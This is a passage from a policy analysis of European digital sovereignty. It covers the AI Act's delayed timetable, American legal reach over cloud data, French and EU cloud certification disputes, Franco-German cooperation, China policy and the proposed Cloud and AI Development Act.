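Most of Velliet's evidence concerns the DSA and is less informative about the AI Act. She says most American technology companies care more about the AI Act, the DMA and the GDPR, because those laws cost them more. Many European companies dislike the AI Act as well. In July 2025 some 50 chief executives, including those of ASML, Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a pause in applying it.

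Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, complained in November 2023 that the Act would favour established companies, which can afford compliance and an "army of lawyers". De Roucy-Rochegonde, who quotes him, writes that France resisted parts of the Act in the name of innovation but really wanted to help Mistral grow.

Mensch has a point, whatever France's motives. Much of the paperwork for an AI system costs about the same whether it has ten customers or ten thousand, which is hard on Europe's small startups. But Le Picard counts knowledge of European regulation among those startups' strengths, so the rules may burden a newcomer from California more than they burden a French company.

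A better argument for delay was that companies could not find out exactly what the Act required. A high-risk system that follows official European standards counts as compliant, but those standards did not exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023. The two European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. They did not publish the first standard, on quality management, until October 2026. De Roucy-Rochegonde was right that standards would matter a great deal, though so far the problem has been the lack of them.

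### The timetable now in force

The EU granted much of the pause in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. These are the dates that changed:

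| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in listed fields, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generators already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
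| At least one national "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The rest of the original timetable stands.

Velliet warned that relaxing rules creates uncertainty, and the way the EU relaxed the AI Act supports her. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. Companies that had waited in the hope of a delay saved money that those preparing on time had already spent. But the European Parliament also cited legal uncertainty as its reason for the postponement, and the duties would have been hard to enforce fairly without standards. The EU created the problem by fixing the dates before the standards were ready.

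Mistral gained less than its support for a pause might suggest, because the omnibus did not postpone the duties for developers of general-purpose models. The delay mainly helps companies that use such models in high-risk products. It may also do only limited harm to the Brussels effect, since rules on the models are the ones most likely to spread. The delay solves little for critics who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only gained time.

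Velliet concedes that American influence on the November 2025 proposals is hard to separate from Europe's own priorities. For the AI Act, the European motives look stronger. Draghi had called for simpler rules before Trump's re-election, and the omnibus began with a request from EU leaders, according to the Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote (2026). That request led to ten such packages, including some on farming, chemicals and animal feed, which have little to do with American tech companies. The EU also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding a ban on sexual images, which Agence Europe links to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. The EU would probably not have added this ban if it were simply giving in to Washington.

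Europe can hold firm and still sometimes amend a law that Washington dislikes. If it refused ever to do so, it would be choosing which laws to keep based on American hostility, which would also be a loss of sovereignty. Velliet's advice is most convincing for individual cases, where the Commission has no good reason to time a fine around trade talks. The Commission did have a good reason to postpone parts of the AI Act, but Washington may not believe that after the delays for Apple, Meta and Google.

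## Cloud rules, China and Franco-German cooperation

European governments could resist American pressure more easily if they agreed on what to protect. Since 2019 they have been trying to write a common security certificate for cloud services, but they still disagree about how far a certified provider may be exposed to American law.

### How American law reaches data in Europe

Some governments require companies to keep data on servers inside the country, a policy known as data localisation. *Data (extra)territoriality*, a study by Badaoui and Norodom that Ifri's technology centre published in March 2026, argues that data localisation cannot protect Europeans by itself, because American companies dominate the European cloud and must obey American law wherever their servers are.

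Suppose a German manufacturer keeps its emails with an American provider, on servers in Frankfurt, and a prosecutor in New York suspects it of paying bribes. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets the prosecutor ask an American judge to order the provider to hand over the emails. The provider then copies them from Frankfurt and hands them over, without a German court having to agree. According to Iteanu Avocats (2026), a French law firm, the act also covers subsidiaries that an American company controls, and the customer and its government may never learn of the handover.

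Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) also allows American intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' data from cloud providers without an individual warrant or a suspected crime. A document of the French Assemblée nationale lists Section 702 among the laws that apply to data held outside the United States.

Local storage still has some value, since a European court can more easily enforce its orders against a data centre in Frankfurt than against one in Virginia. But it makes no difference to the New York prosecutor, because the order applies to the company wherever its servers are. Encryption helps more if only the customer holds the key, but most cloud software, such as an AI assistant that summarises emails, has to decrypt data to work on it. Microsoft told the Assemblée nationale that it systematically contests requests for its customers' data. This may stop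 some requests, but the company has to comply if it loses.

Badaoui and Norodom suggest three approaches for Europe: keeping digital services running in a crisis, making critical infrastructure more resilient, and finding more technology partners that share its values. They expect this to help European companies compete, particularly in AI. The first two approaches deal with the risk of being cut off, but would do little to keep the manufacturer's emails from the prosecutor. New partners could help with that, but they have their own laws. Jean Coumaros, who runs the French cloud company Bleu, told the Capgemini Research Institute (2026) that at least a dozen countries can compel cloud providers to hand over data. Coumaros has an interest in saying so, since Bleu sells protection against such laws.

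### SecNumCloud and the European certificate

France has tried to deal with foreign access through SecNumCloud, a label that its cybersecurity agency awards to cloud services. The label began as a technical standard, but since 2022 it has also set conditions on ownership. The provider must have its head office in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent of it, and all such shareholders together no more than 39 per cent. Amazon cannot meet these conditions, but an American company can license its software to a European company that meets them. S3NS, the Thales subsidiary that runs Google's cloud software, obtained the label in December 2025. French ministries are supposed to use labelled services for their most sensitive data, though few services had qualified by then.

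France wanted similar conditions at the top level of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). *Toward European Digital Sovereignty* (Chimits, Lebaudy and Vauchelle, 2026), published by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, names the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Ireland as the main opponents. They are traditionally more open to foreign suppliers, but they also had a security argument. American providers offer some of the best protection against cyberattacks, which matters most to countries that Russia and China attack often.

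Both sides are right about the danger they describe. A town hall is much more likely to be attacked by criminals than to be the target of an American surveillance order, so it may be safer with Microsoft. A ministry negotiating tariffs with Washington has more reason to worry about American surveillance. A single certificate for both has to put one of these risks ahead of the other.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, removed the sovereignty conditions from its draft certification scheme in 2024, but governments still did not adopt it. Alexandre Sabatou, a French deputy, objects that without those conditions, a provider subject to foreign law could hold a European certificate presented as the highest available. Buyers could misread such a certificate, but a separate rating for legal exposure would solve this.

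Donald Trump's return to office has narrowed the gap. Chimits and colleagues report that the Netherlands is now open to requiring a minimum share of European cloud services in government systems, though not to the strictly European model that France wants. The US government dislikes all such rules. *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) describes how it uses trade policy against countries that try to move data beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act.

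### Keeping Microsoft's software running

Even a cloud service that is safe from searches by American authorities can depend on American software. Bleu runs Microsoft's cloud and office products for French public bodies and sensitive industries, and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, does the same for German public bodies. Both use data centres that Microsoft does not control.

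In April 2025 Microsoft promised that European partners such as these could keep its services running if a court ever ordered Microsoft to suspend those services. It said it would store a backup copy of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use it. This is close to what Badaoui and Norodom mean by continuity, and it is more protection than Anthropic's customers had in June 2026.

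But a copy of the code would keep the software working only for a while. Attackers keep finding new flaws, and few engineers outside Microsoft know the code well enough to repair them. Bleu and Delos were also built for a limited group of customers and would struggle to take over the rest of Microsoft's European business in a crisis. The arrangement would give public bodies time to move to another supplier, if a suitable one exists.

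### Maurice's plan for Paris and Berlin

France and Germany would have to do much of the work of creating such suppliers, but they have recently struggled to work together. In *France-Allemagne*, Maurice (2026) proposes concentrating their cooperation on defence and digital sovereignty. Paul Maurice is the secretary general of Cerfa, Ifri's Franco-German committee, and previously headed the French foreign ministry's section for Germany.

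The worst setback he describes is the joint fighter aircraft, which the two governments launched in 2017 and abandoned in June 2026. Their companies had argued for years over who would lead, how to divide the work and who would own the intellectual property. France regarded the aircraft as part of its strategic autonomy, while Germany wanted shared control. Maurice sees the same difference in their wider defence policies. Germany is rearming quickly but within NATO, whereas France wants Europe to be able to act without the United States. The two countries have also disagreed over energy, frozen Russian assets and the EU's trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur. Germany is also planning its own military satellite network alongside the EU's.

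Maurice wants the Franco-German Council of Ministers, the regular meeting of the two governments, to announce fewer projects and manage a small number of them. His priorities would be air defence, space, AI, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Each project would have a timetable, milestones and measures of progress, and a French and a German minister would share responsibility for it. Other EU countries that share the aims could join from the start. He also wants more regular talks that cover security, industry and technology together.

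Maurice expects digital projects to go better than weapons projects because they are less exposed to political and industrial disputes. His example is Mistral and SAP's plan to develop AI for public administrations. That is an easy case, since Mistral makes models and SAP makes business software, so each supplies what the other lacks. French and German cloud companies, however, would compete for the same contracts, much as the aircraft makers competed to lead the fighter project. A pair of ministers can deal with delays but can't align their governments' interests, and Maurice recognises this when he concludes from the fighter project that big projects fail unless the partners' interests already match.

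### What the two governments have agreed

France and Germany have moved closer on digital policy. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, according to Chimits and colleagues, they agreed explicitly for the first time that Europe must protect its data from extraterritorial laws. Germany had long been wary of digital sovereignty. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies agreed to work together on cloud standards, and Mistral and SAP announced their partnership. Both governments also asked for a delay to some of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which the EU later granted. The final statement was cautious about favouring European suppliers in public contracts, although German Chancellor Friedrich Merz publicly supported the French position.

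France and Germany went further in their *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, dated 17 June 2026. It defines digital sovereignty as the ability to develop, use and control digital technology independently and securely, and divides it into six dimensions: enforcing one's own rules, having technical skills, creating economic value in Europe, protecting data, being able to change suppliers, and having resilient infrastructure. It calls for stricter requirements for more sensitive uses.

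The paper is not legally binding. It commits nobody to spend money, sets no conditions for private companies and excludes defence and national security. It also allows strength in one dimension to make up for weakness in another, so two governments could apply all six dimensions honestly and reach opposite decisions. Delos, for example, could pass because a German company owns it, or fail because it cannot easily replace Microsoft's code.

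France and Germany prefer providers whose parent company has its head office in the EU, but under certain conditions would accept one from a "trusted international partner". Such a partner must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and meet basic standards of data protection. The two countries don't say whether the United States qualifies. Leaving this open probably made it easier to agree on the text, but it doesn't resolve the main dispute over the EUCS.

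The EU's slow progress on Draghi's recommendations is a reason to doubt that agreement in principle will lead to action. The 15 per cent estimate in Ifri's *Under construction*, a Cerfa paper on Europe's economic repositioning, is a rough guide, because it counts a small rule change the same as a huge investment programme. Maurice has the same concern about Paris and Berlin, and warns that ambitious announcements without the means to carry them out only increase frustration.

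### A divided approach to China

European countries have more reason to agree about China, which few of them would call a trusted partner. The European Think-tank Network on China, which includes Ifri, compared how 22 countries deal with China as a technological power. Its June 2026 report, *Fragmented Europe*, finds that their approaches are converging but remain fragmented.

The dispute over Huawei shows how this can happen. In 2020 the EU agreed on a "toolbox" of measures to protect 5G networks from risky suppliers, but each government decided how to apply them. Tim Rühlig, writing for Ifri in June 2025, found that countries weighed politics, cost and technology very differently. Germany, Europe's largest telecoms market, also risked losing a lot of trade with China. It reached a tentative agreement with its network operators only in July 2024. The operators are to remove Chinese parts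 from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace Chinese management software in the rest by the end of 2029. Rühlig considers the agreement largely symbolic.

German interests have changed since. Maurice notes that Chinese competition is now hurting the German car, machine-tool and chemical industries, and a Cerfa collection of November 2026 finds that France and Germany agree on the need to depend less on China. But reducing that dependence can be damaging, as Europeans saw in autumn 2025. The United States extended its restrictions to companies owned by groups it had already sanctioned, which affected Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China responded with broad export controls on products containing its minerals. Chimits and colleagues point out that Washington and Beijing then negotiated a truce on these controls without any Europeans taking part.

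A common policy would also have to cover European investment in China. *Funding A Rival*, an Ifri study of July 2024, examined American and European investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, which could help China's armed forces.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed a common approach to the cloud on 3 June 2026, as part of a technology sovereignty package that also includes a new Chips Act and a strategy for open-source software. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that three non-European companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

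Through the bill, the Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by creating special zones where companies would get permits faster. The bill would also set up a Cloud Leadership Initiative and an AI Leadership Initiative, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

The other part would create four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, a level 1 provider would publish its own statement of conformity after checking, for example, whether customer data are in the EU. At levels 2 to 4, an independent auditor would also check where the staff work, how the provider secures its software supply and whether data may be used to train AI models. Each government would have to assess the risks and decide which level each public service needs. Work that does not affect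 "public order", such as promoting tourism, would face looser requirements.

This could end the deadlock over the EUCS. The Commission would rate sovereignty separately, so the certificate could go back to measuring technical security. The Commission also plans to resume work on the scheme. But levels 2 to 4 require a European cybersecurity certificate, which the EUCS is meant to provide for cloud services. Unless governments adopt the EUCS in time or allow a substitute, the EU will repeat the mistake it made with the AI Act, when it set duties before the standards existed.

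Parliament and the Council must both approve the bill, and European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as in progress on 18 November. Members of Parliament quoted in Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) want the bill to give Europe more control and help its technology companies grow. The evidence behind the bill may be weak. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality-control body, rejected the impact assessment twice, the second time in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

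Critics disagree about whether the bill does too much or too little. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the bill discriminatory (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion think it is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because the public-order test leaves out so much of the public sector (2026, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*). Both could be right if the strict levels shut out American providers but apply to few contracts.

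The bill meets much of what Badaoui and Norodom asked for. It treats continuity of service as a separate problem, covers more than where data is located, and keeps the market open to providers from partner countries that meet the required level. Public buyers could also give credit for value created in Europe, a milder version of the preference for European companies that Mistral wants. France and Germany would get the graduated, risk-based system they describe in their joint paper.

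Maurice's proposals fare less well. The Commission wants to run large research projects jointly with member states, and these could become the open coalitions he has in mind, but only the French and German governments can appoint the ministers and set the deadlines. The bill also leaves each member state's government to judge its own risks, as the 5G toolbox did. This time governments would be legally required to assess them, but one that wants to keep buying American services could still conclude that very few of its activities need the stricter levels.
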